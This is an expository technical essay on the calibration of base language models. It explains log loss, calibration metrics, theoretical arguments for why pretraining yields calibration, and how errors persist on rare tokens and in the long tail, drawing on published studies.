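# How base language models depart from calibrated next-token prediction

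## What base models are trained to do and what calibration means

A language model is a program that, given the opening of a document, computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers make one through pretraining, in which they adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its predictions fit a very large collection of web pages, books and code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the common term "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. A later stage, post-training, turns base models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

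Pretraining pushes a model to give each possible continuation its true probability. Base models come close to this in many respects but depart from it in several systematic ways. They misestimate the probability of rare words, favour words that have already appeared in the text, fall into repetition, and drift when they continue their own output. These faults may have separate causes, such as too little data, too small a network or imperfect training. Or they may all come from an implicit objective, meaning a single goal other than accurate prediction. Deciding between these explanations requires some exact definitions.

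### Tokens and log loss

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1.

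Next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of a whole text, because they multiply:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The rule holds for any distribution over texts, so a model that predicts one token at a time can represent any of them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that the same model can therefore predict existing text or write new text, and that these uses have different requirements. Its example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up such sentences from nothing will mostly write falsehoods.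 Pretraining optimises a model for predicting existing text, as the keyboard does.

Training uses a penalty called log loss, or cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The penalty is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.693 nats for one with probability 0.5, and 4.605 nats for one with probability 0.01. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the penalties for the three tokens in the earlier example (0.693, 1.609 and 0.105) add up to 2.408, the penalty for the whole text. Training repeatedly adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average penalty. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

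This penalty is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next token is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that predicts exactly those figures receives a penalty of 0.357 nats when "tea" comes and 1.204 when "coffee" comes, for an average of 0.611. A model that predicts 90% and 10% receives a smaller penalty for "tea" (0.105) but a larger one for "coffee" (2.303), and its average is 0.765. A more cautious prediction of 50/50 averages 0.693.

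Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) splits the expected penalty into two parts. The first is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the average log loss when the forecast matches that distribution. Here it is 0.611 nats, the lowest average loss any forecast can achieve. The second is the divergence between the forecast and the true distribution, which is zero only when they agree. The 90/10 forecast has a divergence of 0.154 nats.

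This guarantee applies at the minimum of the loss but does not ensure that training reaches it. Kalai and colleagues note that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. Real models fall short of that match, and the definition of log loss does not determine where the remaining error will lie.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. In a standard example, which Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician Philip Dawid, it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. To test a language model in the same way, one collects all the cases in which it gave some token a probability of 70% and checks whether that token came next in 70% of them.

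Calibration tests for image classifiers usually check only the likeliest answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Full-ECE* that this is too narrow for language models, because sampling can select any token and so every probability matters. Checking each token separately does not work either, because most tokens are too rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, they found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times. They therefore pool the whole vocabulary, sort all the probabilities into bins, and compare the average probability in each bin with how often the tokens given those probabilities actually came next. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Pooling can hide miscalibration, though, because overestimates for some tokens can cancel out underestimates for others in the same bin.

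Calibration also depends on the distribution of contexts, because errors in different kinds of text can cancel. Suppose a model gives 70% to its top choice equally often in news reports and in fiction, and that choice is right 80% of the time in news and 60% in fiction. The model is perfectly calibrated over the mixture, but underconfident on news and overconfident on fiction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) states that the definition of calibration "depends crucially on the distribution", and measures calibration separately on each set of questions. The common finding that base models are calibrated token by token is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text on which they were tested.

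A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Kalai and Vempala mention a forecaster who predicts the annual average every day and is "trivially calibrated". If it rains on 30% of days, forecasting 30% every day gives a log loss of 0.611 nats. A better forecaster sorts the days into two equal groups and forecasts 55% for one and 5% for the other, matching how often it rains in each. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a log loss of only 0.443 nats. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that accounts for the difference, in which expected loss equals the uncertainty of the outcome, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination, which is the ability to tell one case from another. Both forecasters have zero miscalibration, so the second forecaster's loss is 0.168 nats lower because of discrimination.

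A language model could imitate the first forecaster by ignoring its context and always assigning each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the corpus. Early trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, came close to this. They are naturally calibrated at the level of tokens, but Kalai and Vempala observe that they mostly produce gibberish.

Another test compares a model's entropy with its log loss on human text. The entropy is the average surprise, by the model's own probabilities, of text it generates. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated when the two are equal. In the tea and coffee example, the 90/10 model has an entropy of 0.325 nats and a log loss of 0.765, so it is very overconfident. A 60/40 model is slightly underconfident, with an entropy of 0.673 and a log loss of 0.632.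 Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a 50/50 model scores 0.693 on both measures whatever the true probabilities are.

### From probabilities to text

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. For example, four candidates might have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities; *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces of those lengths. Temperature adjusts the probabilities before sampling by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the four become roughly 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%, while values of T above 1 make them more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, so k = 2 leaves two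 tokens with rescaled probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 0.9 drops only the last of the four. Top-k and top-p are both forms of truncation, and only sampling at T = 1 without truncation draws tokens according to the model's original probabilities.

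### What counts as a departure of a base model

Strange output from a base model is weak evidence of a fault, because many other things can cause it. The two explanations are alternatives only for apparent faults that remain after four checks.

**Is the fault in the probabilities or the decoding rule?** Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that looks for the most likely continuation as a whole, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university endlessly. With plain sampling, it rambled incoherently about Bolivian cattle. The two decoding rules produced opposite defects from the same probabilities. Decoding can expose a fault as well as create one, since beam search could hardly have found the loop unless the model had made it probable. Measuring the size of the fault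 requires examining the probabilities themselves.

In training, as Cao and colleagues explain, the model predicts the next token of real text. In use, it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. A model can therefore predict human writing very well at every step and still go astray over a page of its own. Calibration is relative to a distribution of contexts, so good results on human text don't guarantee good results on generated text. An error on human text is a failure at the task the model was trained for, while an error that appears only in generated text is a failure to extend that skill to unfamiliar contexts.

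Post-training changes what a model is trained to do. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that rewards are given to single responses, so a model maximises its reward by putting all its probability on the best one. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying far from the pretrained distribution, but post-training can still have a large effect on calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. ChatGPT's habits are therefore poor evidence of how base models behave.

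The boundary between base and post-trained models has become harder to draw. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). It often includes text in the form of instructions and replies. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, and still call the result a base model. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised the share of files a model rebuilt exactly in one coding test from zero to 26.8%. An assistant-like trait in a recent base model may come from midtraining. Older models, or copies saved before midtraining, give cleaner evidence of what pretraining alone produces.

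Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a bias is a systematic error measured against the target a model was trained on. In their example, a program trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones is bad at guessing the sex of older patients. This doesn't show bias, because the program wasn't trained to guess sex. For a base model, the target is the training corpus rather than human readers or the facts, and even a good corpus contains wrong answers. A textbook may print a mistaken solution in order to explain the mistake, so a base model that sometimes continues a question with a wrong answer is doing what it was trained to do.

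Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how far the standards can diverge. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model of the world should give heads 60%. A model meant to name the outcome correctly as often as possible should put 100% on heads. A model of text should match the share of heads in written reports of such tosses, which could be 80% if writers favour the word. They also cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow. The models may be matching the corpus accurately even though they are wrong about the fruit.

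Readers prefer text generated with truncation, but Cao and colleagues note that truncation raises log loss on human writing. Reader preference is therefore a different standard from fit to the corpus. A base model has to be judged against the corpus, which is difficult because almost any context longer than a few words occurs only once. That leaves a single continuation and no frequency to compare with the model's probability. Researchers have to either pool many contexts, which risks letting errors cancel out, or construct texts for which they know the right probabilities in advance.

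## How well calibrated base models are, and why theory expects it

Researchers measure the calibration of language models in at least four ways. They check the probability of the model's top choice, the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, the probability of an answer regardless of wording, or how closely the model's predictions match the words that people would write next. Base models do well on all but the last, which is also the hardest to justify as a standard for them. Their success has a good theoretical explanation, and we can use the same reasoning to see where errors can survive training.

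### Top choices and the whole vocabulary

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), covers only the token the model rates most likely. It groups predictions by the probability of that token, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct predictions, and takes a weighted average of the gaps. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports ECE on 96 English web pages from an August 2026 crawl, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. For ten models from Pythia, an open research family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ECE ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. For thirteen of Alibaba's Qwen base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.6 to 1.3.

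OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, showed similarly close agreement before reinforcement learning and weaker agreement after it. The charts are now mainly of historical interest because they cover only one model and multiple-choice questions, where the next token (A, B, C or D) is the entire answer.

A model that gives its top choice 40% and is right 40% of the time has no error on ECE, however badly it divides the remaining 60%. Full-ECE, the pooled measure that Liu and colleagues introduced, includes the rest of the vocabulary:

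Full-ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |Aₘ − Cₘ|

Here N is the number of positions in the test text, and Bₘ is the set of token probabilities, from all positions, that fall in bin m. Aₘ is the share of these probabilities whose token came next, and Cₘ is their average. Multiplying Cₘ by the size of the bin gives the expected number of these tokens that come next, and multiplying Aₘ by it gives the actual number. Full-ECE is therefore the difference between the expected and actual counts, summed over the bins and divided by N.

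When Liu and colleagues changed the number of bins from 5 to 500 for two models, Full-ECE varied by about 8%, while a measure that treats each token separately varied by 41% to 45%. They also found that Full-ECE fell steadily during the pretraining of Baichuan-2, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. These results show that Full-ECE is stable, but it may still miss the errors that matter.

Liu and colleagues used ten equal-width bins for Baichuan-2, so every probability below 10% falls into the same bin. Suppose the probabilities in this bin sum to 300 over 1,000 positions, and the corresponding tokens occur 300 times. One group of words may have had probabilities summing to 200 but occurred only 100 times, while another had probabilities summing to 100 but occurred 200 times. These errors cancel, so the bin adds nothing to Full-ECE. Nearly all the probabilities a model assigns to rare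 words fall in this bin, so Full-ECE can be low even when the errors on rare words are large.

### Answers with the same meaning

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. It divides its probability among these wordings, so no single token probability gives its confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate that confidence by drawing 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and grouping those with the same meaning. They use text matching to group mathematical answers and a second language model where wording varies more. The largest group is taken as the model's answer, and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of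 the time.

This measure captures what token-level tests miss, but it leaves out the smaller groups. The score is the same whether the other 15 answers all name Rome or each name a different city. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a version that covers every group, and argue that it is too strong to expect in general. Even estimating it would take impractically large amounts of computation when there are many possible answers.

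### The words people would write next

All these measures pool many contexts, so a model can score well on them while being wrong about each individual context. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared people with a model in individual contexts, using the Provo Corpus, a collection of 55 English passages. At each of 2,687 points in these passages, about 40 people had read the text so far and supplied a next word. Ilia and Aziz measured the total variation distance between the distribution of people's answers and the distribution of words sampled from the model. This distance is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common.

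The smallest GPT-2's predictions were an average distance of 0.64 from people's, and those of BLOOM, an open base model with 176 billion parameters, were at 0.61. Two groups of people answering at the same point were 0.42 apart, partly because small groups differ by chance. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's predictions with human ones to bring it to the human level. Further training on passages from the same collection did not help (0.66), so unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain the gap. ChatGPT did worse, at 0.76. GPT-2 came closest to people where the text left little choice, as in completing a fixed verb phrase, and did worst where many words could follow.

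ECE, which scores predictions against the word the author actually wrote, gave the opposite ranking, with an error of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for the group of people. Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for language models. Another reading is that the two tests have different targets. GPT-2 was trained to predict what authors wrote, while the volunteers each supplied one plausible word, and authors may be freer to write something unexpected. GPT-2 may therefore have been better at predicting the corpus. The human comparison is still useful because errors at different points cannot cancel, but a large distance from the human answers does not prove that a base model has failed at its task. Both base models are several generations old.

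### Why lowering the loss produces calibration

Log loss is lowest when every probability is right. Real models never reach that minimum, but calibration requires much less. Kalai and colleagues give a simple version of the argument for this. Let A be the set of texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Let p̂(A) be the share of the model's output that falls in A, and p(A) the share of training texts that do. They measure miscalibration as δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

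Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(s × p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). In other words, δ is the steepness of the loss under this rescaling. Suppose a model puts 80% of its output in A but only 70% of training texts belong there. The slope is 0.1, so lowering s reduces the loss, and it keeps falling until s reaches about 0.58 and the two shares agree. Training a network that is flexible enough to approximate such a rescaling should therefore leave δ small.

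This condition is weak because it concerns a single threshold, and a model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues use δ in a lower bound on a base model's overall error rate. The bound also depends on the share of training facts that appear only once.

Nakkiran and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the meanings of answers. They call a model locally loss-optimal when no adjustment from a specified family would lower its loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%. An obvious adjustment is to lower the probability of every wording of the top answer whenever confidence is 70%, so that confidence becomes 60%. This reduces the loss on those questions by 0.023 nats on average.

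In general, an adjustment in this family multiplies the probability of each wording of the top answer by e^τ(c) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Here c is the model's confidence, and τ is any function with values between −1 and 1. For a small adjustment, the slope of the loss is the average of the product of τ(c) and the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is at a minimum, this average is zero for every τ, so the gap must be zero at every level of confidence. Conversely, if the gap is zero at every level, the slope is zero for every τ. Because log loss is convex in the logarithms of the probabilities, no adjustment in the family, large or small, can then lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues thus prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for this family.

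The proof doesn't show that real models have either property, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no gains from adjustments the model could easily learn. They find this plausible because it doesn't require the model to be optimal in any wider sense. They also cite a theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues, which roughly states that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, the best network in a slightly larger family will have no gains left from them. But training doesn't necessarily find the best network, so the theorem supports the assumption without proving it.

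It remains to establish when an adjustment is easy to learn. The adjustments apply to whole answers, but a language model can only change the probabilities of next tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the translation is simple if the model can compute, at each point in its answer, the probability g that it will end up giving its top answer. The new probability of each token is proportional to the old one multiplied by

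1 + (e^τ(c) − 1) × g

where g is the probability after that token. Lowering confidence in Paris from 70% to 60% requires e^τ(c) to be about 0.643. An opening token that makes Paris certain gets a factor of 0.643, one that rules Paris out keeps a factor of 1, and one such as "It", which leaves Paris 70% likely, gets 0.75. Rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model doesn't need to represent which answer is correct, only which answer it is likely to give.

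This last theorem shows that a small addition to the network could carry out the adjustment, but not that training would find that addition. The complete argument therefore relies on a proved equivalence, an assumption about pretraining, and a further assumption that a network can learn what it has been proved able to represent. Experiments have to test whether the argument holds.

### How the predictions fared

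The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated over meanings when they can anticipate their own answers. It gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with objectives other than log loss, or in chain-of-thought answering, where a model writes out its reasoning first and often cannot predict the answer in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions that OpenAI's models often got wrong). Each prompt included five solved examples to show the model whether to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought.

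Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.017 to 0.031 in these styles, measured by a smoothed version of ECE where 0.01 is one percentage point. With a chain of thought, their errors rose to between 0.202 and 0.230. The post-trained versions of these models had errors of about 0.5 when answering in sentences and 0.10 to 0.15 with a chain of thought.

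Base models using a chain of thought were underconfident. On school arithmetic, the most common answer was almost always correct, but many of the 50 samples contained a mistake and reached a different answer, so confidence was well below accuracy. The theory explains why calibration can fail here, but it doesn't predict whether models will be overconfident or underconfident.

In a comparison of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base model and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The first two were trained with log loss, so the difference suggests that the training objective, rather than the assistant format, is the main cause of the poorer calibration. In their conference abstract, Nakkiran and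 colleagues attribute poorer calibration to instruction tuning in general, a broader claim than this comparison supports.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested how well models can predict their own answers. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles, they trained a small set of extra weights to output the model's eventual answer directly from a GSM8K question. Models whose answers were easy to predict this way tended to be well calibrated. The chain-of-thought cases had high prediction error and high calibration error, as did the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This evidence is supportive but not decisive, because it covers only 15 cases from one model family and one dataset.

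Among base models that answered without a chain of thought, the more accurate ones were not better calibrated over meanings. A weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one if its confidence is suitably low when it gives wrong answers. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same theory to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident. Developers often keep training classifiers to improve accuracy even after the loss on new images starts to rise, whereas developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop training before it rises.

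Ravanbakhsh and colleagues came close to directly testing the assumption about pretraining at the level of tokens. They tried to improve the predictions of 45 finished models with simple corrections, and measured the effect on text not used to fit the corrections. One correction adjusted only the probability of the most likely token, and reduced the loss by at most 0.044%. Others adjusted the temperature, gave every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset, or passed all the probabilities through a small neural network. These each reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. The largest reduction was for a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. For the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion, the best correction reduced the loss by about 0.02%.

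Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that predict one byte at a time. For these models, corrections recovered less than 1% of the estimated loss that a perfect predictor could avoid. Most of the remaining avoidable loss presumably came from failing to use information in the context.

The savings are a lower bound on calibration error, since a better correction might save more. The corrections used only the model's predictions, not the context, so they could not detect an error such as giving too much probability to words that had already appeared in the passage. They could also detect few errors on individual rare tokens, because the most flexible corrections were fitted to 140 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, too little text to contain most of a large vocabulary even once.

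### Where errors can survive

If this account is right, training should remove an error when a simple adjustment would fix it and the fix would noticeably lower the loss on training text. Errors should persist where either condition fails.

Some adjustments to a model's confidence are hard to learn. The clearest case is chain-of-thought answers, where the model would have to predict the outcome of reasoning it has not yet written. Other adjustments could also be hard to learn if they depend on a complicated feature of the context or on how a long passage will turn out.

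Training puts little pressure on other errors because they add so little to the loss. For adjustments to answer confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues derive a lower bound on the possible reduction in loss. The bound is proportional to the square of the calibration error, and the actual reduction can be close to it. Correcting confidence from 70% to 60% reduces the loss by 0.023 nats, but correcting it to 69% reduces the loss by only 0.00024, nearly a hundred times less. Errors on rare tokens can add even less. If a token comes next once in a million positions and a model always gives it twice the correct probability, the average loss rises by about 0.0000003 nats per position. By comparison, the largest Pythia model's total loss in the tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues was about 2.3 nats per token. Although doubling the probability is a large relative error, training puts almost no pressure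 on the model to correct it for any one rare token.

Finally, a model may be given contexts unlike its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because the correct answers differ from what people usually write. According to Cao and colleagues, an earlier study by Percy Liang and others found that models prompted to do classification tasks were almost always overconfident, so good calibration on web pages doesn't carry over to every prompt. Prompts that state the probabilities of the possible outcomes may also be unlike the training text. A model's own output differs from its training text too, and calibration on human text does not guarantee entropy calibration over a whole generated text.

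The same limits apply to an implicit objective. If such an objective shifted probabilities on ordinary text in a simple way that noticeably raised the loss, pretraining would tend to remove the shift. Evidence for an implicit objective would have to come from the same places as evidence for limits of data and capacity, so a departure there does not by itself favour either explanation.

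## Rare tokens and the long tail

A few words are very common and most are rare. Zipf's law holds that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this law exactly, the top word would make up 8.8% of all text. Each of the 40,000 rarest words would make up less than 0.001%, but together they would account for 14%. These rare words form the long tail of the vocabulary, and phrases, sentences and facts have long tails too.

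### What an error in the tail costs

Suppose a token has a true probability of one in a million and a model gives it a tenth of that. Each time the token comes next, the penalty is 2.303 nats (the natural logarithm of 10) higher than it should be. This happens once in a million predictions, so it costs 2.303 millionths of a nat on average. The model has also freed 0.9 millionths of probability for other tokens, which saves about 0.9 millionths of a nat. The net cost is about 1.4 millionths of a nat per prediction:

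10⁻⁶ × ln(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁷) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × ln((1 − 10⁻⁶) / (1 − 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

An error shared by many rare tokens raises the loss much more than an error in just one. If rare tokens make up 10% of the text and a model gives all of them a tenth of their true probability, the loss rises by 0.14 nats. A single adjustment to all rare tokens would remove this error, so training should correct it. But if a model overestimates some rare tokens and underestimates others in no simple pattern, training has to correct each error separately, and each correction lowers the loss by only around a millionth of a nat.

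A rare token's probability in a particular context is hard to learn because most contexts occur only once. A shortage of data is not the main obstacle to learning the token's overall frequency, since even a one-in-a-million token would occur about 5.9 million times in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining.

### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a model's estimates for rare sentences are hard to check. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 Medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and defined the language as whatever this network generates at temperature 0.85. They could then calculate the exact probability of any sentence in the language.

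Next they trained new models on a million sentences from this language, and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models were GPT-2 networks of different sizes and an LSTM, an older type of neural network. For each sentence x, LeBrun and colleagues computed

error(x) = log P_model(x) − log P_true(x)

An error of −2.303 means that the model gave the sentence a tenth of its true probability.

The models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the worse the underestimate. After about five passes through the training data, GPT-2 Medium gave the training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities, but it still underestimated those of new sentences. When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on more data, up to 30 million sentences, the error fell at first and then levelled off above zero. Pretrained GPT-2 models showed the same pattern after further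 training on the artificial language.

The probability missing from real but rare sentences went to heavily corrupted and random text rather than to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few edits and much too high after many. The model also overestimated the probability of strings of randomly chosen tokens.

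Every imperfect model underestimates the probability of sentences drawn from the true distribution on average, because the average error is minus the divergence between that distribution and the model's. The more informative findings are that the error grows as sentences become rarer and that the lost probability goes to ill-formed text.

Even these findings do not prove miscalibration, because a model can be calibrated and still lack discrimination, like the forecaster who predicts the annual average every day. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance, it underestimates the probability of the real date by a factor of 365 and overestimates all the others. LeBrun and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their models may also have been calibrated but lacked discrimination. However, a better model could identify a random string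 of tokens as junk, which it could not do with a wrong birthday.

### Smoothing and truncation

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer a simple account of how probability leaks from real text to junk. They treat a model's prediction as a mixture:

P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

Here Q is a smoothing distribution that spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. A model trained with log loss would smooth its predictions this way because the loss is infinite when a word given zero probability appears. Unless the model can separate impossible words from possible ones exactly, it gets a lower expected loss by giving every word a little probability.

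Suppose λ is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Each impossible word then gets a probability of 0.0000002, and together they get nearly 1%. A word with a true probability of 20% drops only to about 19.8%, but over a sentence of 20 such words the losses multiply, and the sentence's probability falls to 82% of its true value. A similar sentence containing one impossible word should have a probability of zero but gets a positive one.

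This example reproduces the direction of LeBrun and colleagues' results but not every detail. They found larger errors on long sentences than multiplying the average error per token by sentence length would predict. To match this, the smoothing would have to be stronger in some contexts than in others. Uniform smoothing would also raise the probability of a real word whose true chance in its context was below 1 in 50,000, so underestimating rare sentences does not show that models underestimate every rare token.

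In this account, truncation undoes the smoothing by removing words that probably got their probability from Q. Hewitt and colleagues argue that top-p sampling often removes the wrong ones. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" 96%, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only that word. Their method, η-sampling, drops a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold of about 0.0009 and a second threshold that falls as the entropy of the prediction rises. When one word dominates, the fixed threshold applies, which keeps other plausible words. When the entropy is 7 nats, the cutoff falls to about 0.00003, so many more words remain.

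People judged long documents generated with η-sampling more plausible than those generated with earlier methods. This supports the smoothing account only indirectly, because Hewitt and colleagues assumed the mixture and did not measure it in GPT-2. The softmax bottleneck, a limit on the distributions that a network's final layer can express, could also put probability on the wrong words. Truncation cannot restore the right probabilities in the tail, because it removes valid rare words along with the wrong ones. Truncation matters most in long texts, where a single rare token can spoil everything after it.

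### Evidence from newer models

Some next tokens have a true probability of zero, which allows a direct test of whether models leak probability onto impossible tokens. For example, a tokenizer that has a single token for "sandwich" will not normally split the word into "sand" and "wich", so training text will not contain that split. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) measures how much the loss falls when such invalid tokens are ruled out. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the reduction was 0.00029 nats per byte with 1 billion parameters and 0.00021 with 7 billion. At four bytes per token, this implies that the models put roughly 0.12% and 0.08% of their probability on invalid tokens. The leak is small and shrinks as models grow, but the test covers only one kind of leak, and perhaps one that is easy to learn to avoid.

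*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models with people who filled in the next word of a sentence. The models gave only about 25% probability to words that 75% of people chose, and spread their probability more evenly than people spread their guesses. As in Ilia and Aziz's comparison, the models were not trained to match people's guesses, so the more even spread resembles smoothing but doesn't establish it.

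It is less clear which contexts are hardest. LeBrun and colleagues built versions of their language with different temperatures and found smaller errors at higher entropy. Hewitt and colleagues also assume less smoothing at high entropy, although they call this their most tenuous assumption. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. They find that next-token distributions with many plausible outcomes take more capacity to store and more training steps to fit. They confirmed this on synthetic tasks with known probabilities and saw signs of it in models trained on real data.

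The two results may be compatible, because the studies compared different things. LeBrun and colleagues compared sentences with the same true probability in different languages. A sentence with a probability of one in a billion is more unusual in a predictable language than in a varied one, so its probability may be harder to estimate in the predictable language. Zucchet and colleagues compared how accurately networks learn whole next-token distributions.

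### Facts that appear once

A corpus also provides an estimate of how much it leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, sets the total probability of unseen items equal to the share of the sample made up of singletons, the items that occur exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, in which 20 people appear once, 8 appear twice and 16 appear four times. Singletons make up 20 of the 100 statements, so about 20% of future birthday statements should be about people who don't appear in the corpus.

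To see why, remove one of the 100 statements at random and check whether the other 99 mention the same person. They fail to do so exactly when the removed statement was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. Because unseen people need a share of the probability, those already seen must give some up. The general formula for an item seen m times is

P = (m + 1) / N × Nₘ₊₁ / Nₘ

where N is the size of the sample and Nₘ is the number of different items seen m times. For a person seen once, this gives 2/100 × 8/20, or 0.8%, instead of the 1% that a simple count suggests.

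Larger samples do not quickly solve this problem. LeBrun and colleagues found that, in a large web corpus, sequences of three or more words still had a significant chance of being new after ten million examples. Cao and colleagues point out that when a distribution has a heavy tail, larger samples keep turning up new rare items.

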